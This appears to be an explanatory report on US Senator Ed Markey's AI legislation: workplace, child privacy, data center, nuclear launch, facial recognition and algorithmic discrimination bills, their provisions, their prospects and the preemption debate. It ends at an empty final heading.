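# Senator Ed Markey's AI Bills and His Fight Against Overriding State AI Laws

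## Who is Ed Markey, and what does he want Congress to do about AI?

Edward J. Markey is a Democratic US senator from Massachusetts and one of the longest-serving members of Congress. He entered the House of Representatives in November 1976 and moved to the Senate in 2013, after winning a special election for John Kerry's old seat, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Markey defeats Moulton in US Senate primary*. He had written close to a dozen AI bills by July 2026, according to *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech* (Stan, 2026). They deal with workplace software, chatbots that children use, health care, data centers and discrimination by algorithms. He has also written bills on AI in nuclear launch decisions and on government use of facial recognition. Since 2025 he has been one of Congress's main opponents of attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

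### His record before AI

Much of Markey's work on technology began with telecommunications. He helped write the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the first thorough rewrite of US communications law since 1934. As part of it, he helped establish E-Rate, which gives schools and libraries discounts on internet access, with larger discounts for those serving poorer communities. *Sen. Markey Now Has a 6-Part Agenda for AI Harms* (Saxena, 2026) recounts that he was among the House members who wrote the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998. COPPA requires websites aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. The law does not cover teenagers, and Markey has spent years trying to extend it to them.

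Markey has also long worked on nuclear arms control. In 1982 he introduced a House resolution for a mutual freeze on US and Soviet nuclear weapons, and he has since sponsored bills to stop a president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war. His 2023 bill on AI and nuclear launch is as much about arms control as about technology.

Markey, who is 80, won reelection in 2026 against two opponents who both attacked his age. He took 65.6 percent of the vote in the Democratic primary against Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts congressman. In November he beat the Republican John Deaton with 63 percent, according to *Healey, Markey Cruise to Reelection in Massachusetts Midterms* (Ruiz-Macias, 2026). Markey has said that this was his last Senate race. His new six-year term gives him three more two-year Congresses to pass his bills.

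### What the new majority changes for him

Democrats will take control of the Senate in January 2027 with 56 seats to the Republicans' 44, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026). The Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee matters most for Markey's AI bills. It handles telecommunications, consumer protection, and much technology policy. Senator Markey's office's *Committee Assignments* lists him on the full committee and on its subcommittees for telecommunications and media and for consumer protection, technology, and data privacy.

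If Democrats won the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington, not Markey, would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee. The committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress* lists her as the ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party, and Ted Cruz of Texas as the Republican chairman. The majority party picks the chairs, and seniority has historically mattered most, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. Markey would more likely chair the Small Business and Entrepreneurship Committee, which has little to do with his AI bills. He became its ranking member in January 2025, according to his office's *Senator Markey to Lead as Top Democrat on Small Business* (2025).

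Markey gains a chair from his own party on the Commerce Committee. The chair decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, and under Cruz, Markey's bills needed a Republican's goodwill to get either. Investigations also become easier. The committee generally needs either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena, according to Jenner & Block, and Democrats should now be able to win such a vote without Republican help. None of this is formal yet. K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) notes that members of a committee's minority typically keep their places when control changes, but that the parties settle assignments and leadership only as the new Congress convenes in January.

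### How a bill moves, and how it dies

A senator introduces a bill by filing its text. The Senate gives the bill a number and refers it to the committee that covers its subject. Other senators can cosponsor the bill to show support, but that does not by itself advance it. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full Senate, but it does nothing with most bills.

The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent if no senator objects. Otherwise, supporters usually need 60 votes to end debate before the final vote, which takes only a simple majority. The House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

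Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end expires, even if one chamber has passed it. Its sponsor can reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it gets a new number and starts again in committee. Reintroduction is routine, and a bill that appears in three Congresses has usually failed to become law in the first two. The 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, so Markey will have to reintroduce any of the bills below that have not become law by then.

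Few bills pass on their own, so members try to attach them to larger ones. They often choose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, because it nearly always passes. Another option is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Each provision in a reconciliation bill must affect federal spending or revenue more than incidentally. Most of what Markey proposes is regulation and would struggle to qualify. His opponents tried to use reconciliation in 2025 to pass a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate Commerce Committee has a record of the amendment that Cantwell and Markey filed to remove it.

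A Democratic majority does not guarantee that Markey's agenda will pass, mainly because the Senate needs 60 votes to end debate. With 56 seats, Democrats need at least four Republicans. They could change the rule, but that looks less likely since Chuck Schumer kept the party leadership against a challenge from Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to change how the filibuster works (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). Donald Trump can also still veto bills.

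### Preemption and a federal floor

Preemption means federal law overrides state law, so states can no longer make or enforce their own rules on a matter. A federal floor is a national minimum standard that leaves states free to set stricter rules.

Markey can write national rules for AI and also fight preemption without contradicting himself, because a federal law can set a minimum standard without overriding stricter state laws. Suppose one state requires a chatbot company to delete a child's data within 10 days of a parent's request, and Congress then passes a law allowing 30 days. If the federal law preempts state rules on the subject, the 10-day rule is void and companies have 30 days everywhere. If the federal law only sets a minimum, the stricter state keeps its 10-day rule, and families in every other state get at least the 30-day guarantee. The outcome depends on a clause that may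 be only one line long.

### The AI Accountability Agenda

On July 10, 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) released *AI Accountability Agenda: Taking Power Back from Big Tech*. It groups his bills under six priorities: workers, the privacy and safety of children and teenagers, civil rights, health care, the energy and environmental impact of data centers, and "sharing the AI wealth". Much of it collects legislation he had already introduced. The main new item was a draft bill on data centers.

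Markey's central bill for workers is the No Robot Bosses Act, which would put safeguards on employers' use of AI and other automated systems to make decisions such as whom to hire or fire. A companion bill, the Stop Spying Bosses Act, would curtail workplace surveillance. Another, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would ban dangerous speed quotas, whether a manager or an algorithm sets them. Like several other parts of Markey's agenda, the warehouse bill extends beyond AI. Markey had introduced all three bills by July, and his office reported no further progress on any of them.

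The agenda's two bills on children are at very different stages. Markey has introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would require AI companies to build privacy safeguards into their chatbots. The Senate has passed the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0) by unanimous consent, after which it still needed to pass the House. It would extend the 1998 law's approach to teenagers, ban targeted advertising to minors, strictly limit the personal information that companies may collect from them, and give families an "eraser button" to delete a child's data. By the office's account, no other bill in the agenda had passed either chamber. Unanimous consent is weaker evidence of support than a recorded vote, since a senator with doubts can stay quiet, but any Republican senator could have stopped the bill and none did.

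Markey has introduced the Right to Override Act, a health care bill that addresses cases where a nurse or doctor disagrees with an AI system's recommendation but worries about being punished for ignoring it. The bill would require health care facilities and health plans to create a way for a human to override AI decisions, and it would protect staff who depart from a recommendation in their best judgment for the patient. It would not stop a hospital from buying or using any particular system. Its practical effect would probably depend on whether staff have the time and confidence to use the override.

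Markey has two proposals on data centers. The AI Environmental Impacts Act would require AI data centers to report their energy use and environmental effects, and would fine those that fail to comply. His office listed it among the legislation he had authored and gave no sign of committee action. The Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act would go much further. In July it was still a discussion draft, a text that a member circulates for comment before introducing it. It would require a company to get a federal certificate before building a data center, and to qualify, the company would have to meet minimum standards on energy, environmental and economic impacts. The bill would also make data centers pay for the grid infrastructure they need, fund enough clean energy and storage to cover their demand, and commit to high labor standards.

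Stan adds that the certificate would come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, and would have to confirm that a site "will not harm the public interest". That wording is close to the test the FCC has applied to broadcast licenses since 1934, and it reflects Markey's background in telecommunications law. It also gives whoever runs the agency a lot of discretion. The president nominates the FCC's commissioners and chooses its chair, so the certificate could be hard to get under one administration and a formality under the next. The bill would avoid this problem only if the minimum standards were specific.

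Markey's civil rights priority includes the AI Civil Rights Act and the Eliminating BIAS Act, both aimed at discrimination by algorithms. To share the wealth, he proposes the Equal Tax Act, which would tax investment income at the same rate as wages for people who make more than $1 million a year. The top federal rate is now 20 percent on long-term capital gains and 37 percent on wages. Although Markey uses AI to argue for the bill, it is a general tax measure that would treat gains from AI shares the same as gains from real estate. It is the only item on his agenda that clearly fits reconciliation, but tax bills go to the Finance Committee, where Markey has no seat.

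### Immediate harms and catastrophic ones

Senator Markey's office presented the agenda as a response to the "immediate harms of AI". Markey said the conversation about AI had focused for too long on what comes next, when people needed answers about what was already happening to them. None of the six priorities deals with catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted mass killing or the loss of human control over AI systems, and none would limit frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

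Markey has addressed catastrophic risks from AI in bills outside this package. In 2023, he and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which would have had federal health officials assess whether AI could help someone develop new pathogens or biological weapons. That bill and his nuclear launch bill from the same year each deal with AI's risks in a single dangerous field. Neither would restrict how powerful a model a company may train, which is the question that divides people who work on frontier AI policy.

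### Can any of it pass?

Stan questioned the package's feasibility on the day of its release, calling the politics "brutal" and saying the United States was already years behind Europe. Republicans then controlled both chambers, and the package takes on employers, technology companies and data center builders at once, which gives many people a reason to oppose it. The November elections removed part of that difficulty, but the package still needs Republican votes and a presidential signature.

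Markey has not answered Stan directly, but his keynote at the National Press Club on December 1, 2026 amounts to a reply. In it, he suggested that the politics favor action and that the risk for members of Congress is doing too little. Saxena reported that Markey called the midterms a referendum on AI and the data centers that power it, and argued that voters want protections and will still be unsatisfied in two years if their representatives come back with nothing. He compared the moment to the arrival of broadband and asked whether the AI revolution would "benefit everyone or just the companies that stand to profit".

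Two weeks earlier, Markey had given a different account of the election. In an interview on November 17, he said the vote had been about affordability and accountability, and he proposed that Senate Democrats give each of the opening weeks of 2027 to a single priority. *Markey pushes priority-a-week agenda for Dems; not committed on Senate leader* (Forry, 2026) lists the priorities he named, starting with a ban on stock trading by members of Congress and the president. The others were reversing cuts to Medicaid, health insurance subsidies, education and environmental programs, expanding Medicare, and abolishing ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. AI was not on the list. The omission may mean little, since a senator will naturally stress different things to a neighborhood newspaper than at a conference on broadband and AI. But Senate floor time is scarce, and his AI bills will compete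 for it with the priorities he named for those opening weeks.

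## Which government uses of AI has he tried to forbid?

Markey has tried to stop the government from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to identify people by their faces, although most of the bills on his 2026 agenda would regulate companies and employers. Neither ban has become law. Congress has adopted a mild policy statement on AI and nuclear weapons, but the Senate committee's draft of the latest defense policy law contains a prohibition.

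### The nuclear launch bill

Markey introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2023 with Democratic Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Ken Buck of Colorado. Buck accepted that the military could use AI for other purposes but called using it to deploy nuclear weapons without a human chain of command "reckless" (Musto, 2023, *Massachusetts Democrat calls for legislation to keep artificial intelligence away*).

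The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, a U.S. Senate bill, would prohibit spending federal money to use an autonomous weapons system that lacks meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The ban covers only use, so the Pentagon could still research or build such a system.

Markey's bill uses the definition of an autonomous weapons system in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, as it stands on the day the bill becomes law. The directive's 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". That includes weapons that a person supervises and can override.

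The bill defines meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use. This is stricter than the Pentagon's standard, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Very few autonomous weapons could meet the bill's definition, because a human does not control the selection of targets if the weapon picks them, even if an officer can press a stop button. The bill would probably forbid any nuclear use of a weapon in its autonomous mode.

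The bill does appear to let the president approve a launch that AI recommends. Suppose software analyzes satellite and radar data, reports that missiles are on their way, and recommends a launch against a list of targets, which the president then approves. Warning software that fires nothing is arguably not a weapon system, and the directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Even if lawyers treated the software and the missiles as a single system, it could not attack anything until a person had approved the targets, so the directive would classify it as semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons may identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention and even time the shot, provided the operator decides which targets to attack.

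This gap matters because a president facing a missile attack might have only minutes to decide. A president who cannot check the software's conclusions in that time may simply accept them. The bill sets no minimum for the time or information the human must have. Its findings quote a broader commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. "Informing" would seem to cover the warning software, but the funding ban has no equivalent wording. The bill also says that AI should not make any decision to launch, but only as a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, and in this example the president still makes the decision.

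### Can the Pentagon be trusted to keep its own rule?

Musto described the bill as codifying Pentagon policy, which already required a human in the loop. An administration can change its own policy without asking Congress but cannot repeal a statute, which seems to be why the sponsors wanted to codify the requirement.

That reply grew stronger in 2026, when a president's signature was enough to remove a written prohibition. On June 5, Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Joe Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from the loop in nuclear decisions. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex. This is no evidence that the military has given AI any role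 in a launch. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected to the memorandum more generally in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

The memorandum also ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Markey tied his definition to the directive as it stands on enactment, so a revision could narrow his ban only if it came before then. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the previous revision changed the 2012 definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator", and the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person anyway.

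A new version could change more. The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that chose its own targets under supervision could meet that standard but not Markey's. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them, and observed that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

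### The nuclear ban in the defense bills

In July 2023 Markey filed more than a dozen amendments to that year's NDAA, one of which would have barred AI from nuclear launch decisions. The amendment did not become law. His 2023 bill expired with the 118th Congress, although some web pages say that Congress enacted it.

Congress did enact section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which may explain some of the confusion. The text, available in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, declares a US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The section withholds no money and has no penalty. It also concerns how people carry out a decision more than how the president reaches one, and it is favorable toward using AI for planning and for the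 security of early warning networks. It would therefore do little to restrict the warning software in the example above.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, finished on June 10, 2026. The draft would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft's language on autonomous weapons and AI largely follows a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. But Liang traces the nuclear ban to what Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck sought in 2023.

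The committee's ban is broader than Markey's in that it covers AI generally, not only autonomous weapons systems. It might also cover software that advises the president, if lawyers decide that asking for a recommendation counts as using AI "for" the decision. On June 2, Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include it. Under the committee's text, AI could apparently draw up the target list as long as a person decided to launch.

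For autonomous weapons in general, the draft keeps the Pentagon's phrase about appropriate human judgment and adds requirements meant to make it more specific. Operators would need ways to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive and leave the details to the department. Liang connects the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

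By October 15, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Negotiators for the two chambers must agree on a single text, and they can drop the nuclear clause then even if nobody speaks against it.

### The facial recognition moratorium

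Markey's Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act would affect far more of the government's daily work. It would ban government use of these technologies until Congress lifted the ban. Markey introduced the bill in 2020, 2021 and 2023.

The Senate's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* would bar federal agencies and officials from acquiring, possessing, accessing or using biometric surveillance systems in the United States. The ban would cover software that recognizes people by face, voice or gait, or that infers things like emotions and associations from their faces and bodies. Fingerprints and palm prints would be exempt. Agencies also could not use information from another organization's system, so the FBI could not avoid the ban by asking a state police force or a private company to run a search. The ban would apply to contractors and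 in airports and border zones, with no exception for emergencies such as a search for a kidnapped child.

To lift the ban, Congress would have to pass a law explicitly authorizing a particular use. The law would need to specify who could use the system and for what, how long they could keep the data, and how accurate the software must be, with accuracy rates by gender, skin color and age. It would also need to protect due process, privacy and free speech. A later Congress could still pass a looser law, since one Congress cannot bind the next. The conditions would mainly stop agencies from claiming that a vaguely worded statute gave them permission.

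The bill would use federal grants to pressure state and local police to stop using the technology, rather than banning their use directly. Starting in the first fiscal year after enactment, a state or local government could receive Byrne grants, a major source of federal money for local policing, only if it followed a law or policy substantially similar to the federal ban. A city could keep using the technology if it gave up the grants. States and cities could also adopt stricter limits than the federal ones.

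People whose rights an agency violated could sue the federal government. A court could award actual and punitive damages and legal fees, or order the agency to stop. State attorneys general could also sue, and the responsible officials could face anything from retraining to dismissal. The federal government could not use information obtained through the violation as evidence, except in a case about the violation itself. That rule would not help a defendant charged by a state prosecutor after a local police search.

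The 2020 and 2021 bills never reached a vote, according to Engadget's *Legislation to ban government use of facial recognition hits Senate*. The 2023 bill went to the Judiciary Committee, where Markey has no seat, and LegiScan's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (2023) lists no action after that.

### How often does the software get faces wrong?

*Pressley, Jayapal, Markey, Merkley Lead Colleagues on Bill to Ban Government Use* (2023), the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Ayanna Pressley's office, cited research finding that software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black, Brown and Asian people than white men. It also noted that police had wrongly arrested several Black men after false matches.

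The "100 times" figure appears to come from a 2019 test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that evaluates face recognition software. NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. In one-to-one comparisons, which check whether two photographs show the same person, the algorithms often produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, so the sponsors quoted the top of the range. Results varied a lot between algorithms, and the gaps were much smaller for failures to match two photographs of the same person.

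Police more often need a one-to-many search, which compares an unknown suspect with everyone in a database. NIST found that false match rates in these searches were highest for African American women, but some of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable gap between groups.

These results are seven years old, and the best software has improved since. But even software that wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in a million would produce about ten false matches in a search through 10 million photographs, though it would be very unlikely to make a false match in a single airport check. Security camera footage is also often worse than the photographs NIST used in 2019.

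Police departments generally defend face recognition as a source of leads, which officers must then confirm with other evidence. In 2018, police in Maryland used it to identify the gunman in the Capital Gazette newsroom shooting after he refused to give his name. The Security Industry Association, which represents makers of security technology, has opposed blanket bans. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, argued in 2020 that the best algorithms in NIST's test showed little or no bias.

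The case for treating face recognition matches as leads depends on officers investigating them further. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software wrongly matched his driver's license photograph to footage of a shoplifter. Detroit agreed in a 2024 settlement that its police would not arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone. That rule addresses arrests like Williams's without a ban, but it doesn't help people who object to the searches themselves.

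Many of the bill's supporters object to the searches themselves. India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called government face surveillance harmful "even under strict regulations or if the technology was 100% accurate". Markey's bill, however, would let Congress approve uses that meet accuracy standards. Someone who mainly fears false arrests could accept that compromise, but it wouldn't reassure someone who fears that the government will track protesters, since accurate software would make tracking them easier.

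Markey has also pressured companies, though the moratorium would not restrict private use. In 2020 he questioned Clearview AI, which had built a face search engine from photos it collected online and sold access to police. In October 2025 he urged Amazon to drop a face recognition feature for its Ring doorbells. The feature would scan visitors whether or not they had agreed.

### Face recognition by immigration agents

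Since 2025, Markey has focused on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). In an earlier letter, *Senators Markey and Wyden Urge ICE to End Orwellian Use*, he and Ron Wyden of Oregon objected that ICE was using face recognition and data brokers to build a "dragnet surveillance system".

The newer dispute concerns Mobile Fortify, an app that lets ICE agents check someone's identity by pointing a phone at their face or fingertips. On September 11, 2025, Markey, Wyden and Jeff Merkley of Oregon demanded that ICE stop using it. They argued that face recognition was unreliable and that people who believe the government is watching them are less likely to protest, according to Engadget's *Senators demand ICE cease use of facial recognition app*. ICE did not answer, and Markey wrote again on November 3 with three other senators, according to his office's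 *Markey, Colleagues Press ICE Again on Use of Invasive Facial Recognition* (2025). By then, videos had shown agents using the app on the street. The letter described one in which an officer looks at his phone and asks a boy to verify his name, according to Biometric Update's *Senators demand ICE halt use of Mobile Fortify app*.

The Department of Homeland Security has defended the app as a lawful way to verify identity and immigration status. EPIC (2026) objected that ICE lets nobody opt out and keeps the data for 15 years, so a US citizen scanned by mistake could stay in the system until the 2040s.

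On February 5, 2026, after earlier sending letters, Markey introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act with Merkley, Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington. In the announcement from Jayapal's office, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), Markey said that the administration was using the technology not for public safety but "to silence lawful speech and to punish dissent". The announcement also lists his other surveillance letters, including one asking CBP to stop using license plate readers and predictive algorithms to flag drivers with suspicious travel patterns, and another asking ICE to confirm or deny that it kept a "domestic terrorists" database of protesters.

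The Senate's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* reuses much of the moratorium bill, including the right to sue and the limits on evidence. It covers fewer agencies but restricts them more. It has no procedure for Congress to authorize exceptions, and agents would have to delete everything they had collected for these systems, including older data, within 30 days of enactment. It also covers local police officers authorized by the federal government to enforce immigration law. Markey also narrowed the fingerprint exemption so that it no longer covers prints taken from a distance, which could matter for an app that reads fingerprints without contact.

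Besides covering street patrols, the ban would apparently stop CBP officers from using face recognition to check travelers arriving at airports. The government has a stronger case there because officers have to verify everyone's identity anyway. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, a separate bill that Merkley leads with the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would restrict face recognition in airport screening but not ban it. When Markey introduced his ICE bill, only Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders backed it.

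## How would his bills stop algorithms from discriminating?

Markey's bills on algorithmic discrimination would let companies keep using software to decide whom to hire or lend to. But companies would have to test the software, and people could sue over unequal results that a company could not justify. His face recognition bills go further and would ban the technology outright. None of these bills has passed either chamber.

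### The bill on online platforms

Markey and Representative Doris Matsui of California introduced the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act in May 2021, according to his office's *Senator Markey, Rep. Matsui Introduce Legislation to Combat Harmful Algorithms* (2021). Markey reintroduced it in July 2023. It covers commercial websites and apps where users post content, such as social networks.

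Markey's 2023 bill, the *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act*, would ban platforms from discriminating when they advertise or offer jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or education. For example, a platform could not show a job advertisement only to men. The bill would also ban platforms from using personal information to deceive people about how to vote. A broader clause covers algorithms that affect any of these opportunities except health care. If such an algorithm produced unequal outcomes between groups, the platform could use it only to meet a compelling need that it could not meet in a less discriminatory way.

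Platforms would have to tell users what personal information their algorithms use, where it comes from and how the algorithms weigh it when choosing what to show. They would also have to describe how they moderate content. All but small businesses would have to publish yearly moderation statistics and keep a public library of advertisements, showing who paid for each one and whom it targeted.

The bill would not cover most of the software that makes decisions about people, because banks and employers are not online platforms. Markey's AI Civil Rights Act would also cover banks and employers.

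### Where the AI Civil Rights Act came from

Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024 and a revised version on December 2, 2025. Both closely follow the *Online Civil Rights Act*, a 2023 model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The model bill has the same ban on discrimination and the same sequence of checks and audits, under the same section numbers. The Lawyers' Committee had borrowed from Markey's platform bill.

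Markey left out the model bill's privacy rules, which would stop companies from collecting more data than they need and require consent before they train an algorithm on someone's data. The model bill would also let people demand an explanation of some high-risk decisions, while Markey's bill only tells the FTC to study that idea.

### Which software and which decisions it covers

The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* defines a covered algorithm as a machine-learning or similarly complex process that makes, shapes or assists a consequential action. Such an action materially affects access to, or the terms of, things like jobs, housing, credit, health care or justice. The bill places duties on both the developer, who builds or substantially modifies the algorithm, and the deployer, who uses it for a commercial act.

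Software that ranks résumés would count even if a recruiter made every final choice. A 2025 experiment at the University of Washington supports including it. Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, they went along with it up to 90 percent of the time.

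### What counts as discrimination

The bill would ban developers and deployers from offering or using a covered algorithm in a way that causes a disparate impact, meaning an unjustified difference in effect on people with a protected characteristic. The ban would apply even if no one intended the difference. Protected characteristics include race, sex, religion, disability and age, along with some that federal job discrimination law does not generally protect, such as income level and limited English.

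In a hypothetical case, an employer's résumé screener passes 300 of 1,000 younger applicants and 180 of 1,000 older ones, so the older group's pass rate is 60 percent of the younger group's. With groups this large, chance is not a plausible explanation. An older applicant who sues can treat the screener as a single practice, without identifying which part causes the gap, unless the company proves that the screener's parts are separable.

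The gap alone does not make the screener illegal. The company can defend it by proving that the screener is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, and nondiscriminatory interest", such as finding people who will do the job well. The company might show that people hired through the screener perform better than those hired before. Saving recruiters some time would probably not be enough.

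Now suppose the screener marks down people who graduated long ago, and an expert builds a version that ignores graduation dates. The new version predicts job performance equally well and passes 250 younger applicants and 230 older ones. The gap falls from 12 percentage points to 2, and the company's defense fails because another practice could serve the same interest with a less unequal effect. The bill does not specify who must prove that such an alternative exists, or whether the company had to know about it. Under existing job discrimination law on race and sex, the worker must prove that the alternative exists and that the employer refused to adopt it.

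The definition of disparate impact sets no numerical threshold. A 1978 federal guideline on hiring by race, sex and ethnicity treated it as a sign of discrimination if a group's pass rate was below four fifths of the highest group's. The invented screener would easily fail that test, but real gaps can be much smaller. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4o, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Given similar qualifications, the models scored women higher and Black men lower, and the researchers estimated that this could shift the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced those five.

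A two-point gap would often satisfy the four-fifths guideline, yet it could deny 2,000 people a chance if 100,000 applied. Courts would have to decide whether a gap that small counts under Markey's bill. The 2025 version makes their decisions harder to predict because it adds a requirement that the impact "prevent" equal enjoyment of an opportunity. A company might argue that a small gap hinders equal enjoyment without preventing it, but a court could just as easily hold that any real gap prevents *equal* enjoyment.

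The bill would change the law a lot for older job applicants, because two federal appeals courts have ruled that the existing age discrimination law lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate impact claims. The bill would also settle whether people can sue the companies that make hiring software. Workday, which sells such software, argued in a California case that federal job discrimination law did not cover it. In 2024 a judge let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent for employers.

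### Checks and audits

Lawsuits come after the damage, so the bill would also require companies to look for problems in advance. Before offering or using a covered algorithm, the developer and the deployer would each have to check whether it could plausibly cause harm. Harm mainly means a more than trivial adverse effect based on a protected characteristic, but it also includes coercion and violations of constitutional rights. A company that found no plausible harm would file its reasoning with the FTC and could go ahead.

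If harm was plausible, the company would have to hire an independent auditor. The developer's audit would cover the algorithm's design, its training data and any testing across demographic groups, and would recommend ways to reduce harm. The deployer's audit would cover the company's planned use of the algorithm and whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate for that purpose. Because each deployer would need its own audit, a hiring tool with 500 customers could require 501 audits. Companies would send the full results to the FTC and publish summaries. They would also have to certify that harm or disparate impact was unlikely.

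The auditor could not be anyone who had worked on the algorithm or had a financial stake in a company that sells or uses it. But the company would still choose and pay the auditor, who might want to be hired again. The 2024 version excluded anyone with a contract with the company, which arguably ruled out every auditor it could hire. Markey fixed this in 2025 by adding an exception for the audit contract.

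Once the algorithm was in use, the deployer would have to check every year whether it had caused harm. If it had, the deployer would hire an independent auditor for a full assessment and send the developer a summary. The developer would review these summaries each year to see whether customers were using the algorithm as agreed, whether it performed as well as it had in testing, and whether it needed changes.

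The weak point is that each company does its own first check. The employer in the example would notice its 12-point gap only if it compared pass rates by age, and a company that didn't make that comparison might find no harm and owe no audit. Much of the system's value would depend on the FTC's rules for what these checks must consider, which the agency would have two years to write.

### Human decisions, notices and lawsuits

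Markey said the bill rested on "equity, accountability and choice", according to Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025). To provide that choice, the FTC would have two years to write rules on when people could opt out of an algorithm and have a human decide, and when they could appeal an algorithm's decision to a human. The agency would have to consider whether a human alternative was feasible, so people might not have that choice for every decision.

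Deployers would have to give a plain-language notice of no more than 500 words when someone first dealt with a covered algorithm. Companies would also have to publish a longer account of their practices and the data they use.

The FTC would enforce the law, including against banks, airlines and nonprofits, which are normally outside much of its authority. State attorneys general could sue for the greater of $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of a company's average annual revenue. The bill would also create a private right of action, which lets individuals sue without waiting for a government agency. A court could award them the greater of three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Companies could not use arbitration clauses signed before the dispute to keep these cases out of court.

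The possible damages are large but hard to estimate because the bill does not say how to count violations. If older applicants had passed the hypothetical screener at the younger group's rate, 120 more of them would have got through. Damages would be $1.8 million if each of those 120 applicants counts as one violation, or $15 million if all 1,000 older applicants are counted.

Because the bill leaves duties under other federal, state and local laws in place, it would set a minimum federal standard, as Whitford (2025) reported in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch*. The 2025 version adds that no rule under the act may weaken the requirements of a federal or state agency.

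The 2025 bill's new section 204, on retaliation and whistleblowers, modestly expands the protections in the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024*. The 2024 bill already protected people who exercised their rights or reported violations, and section 204 adds people who raise concerns or cooperate with investigations.

### Would it cover the government?

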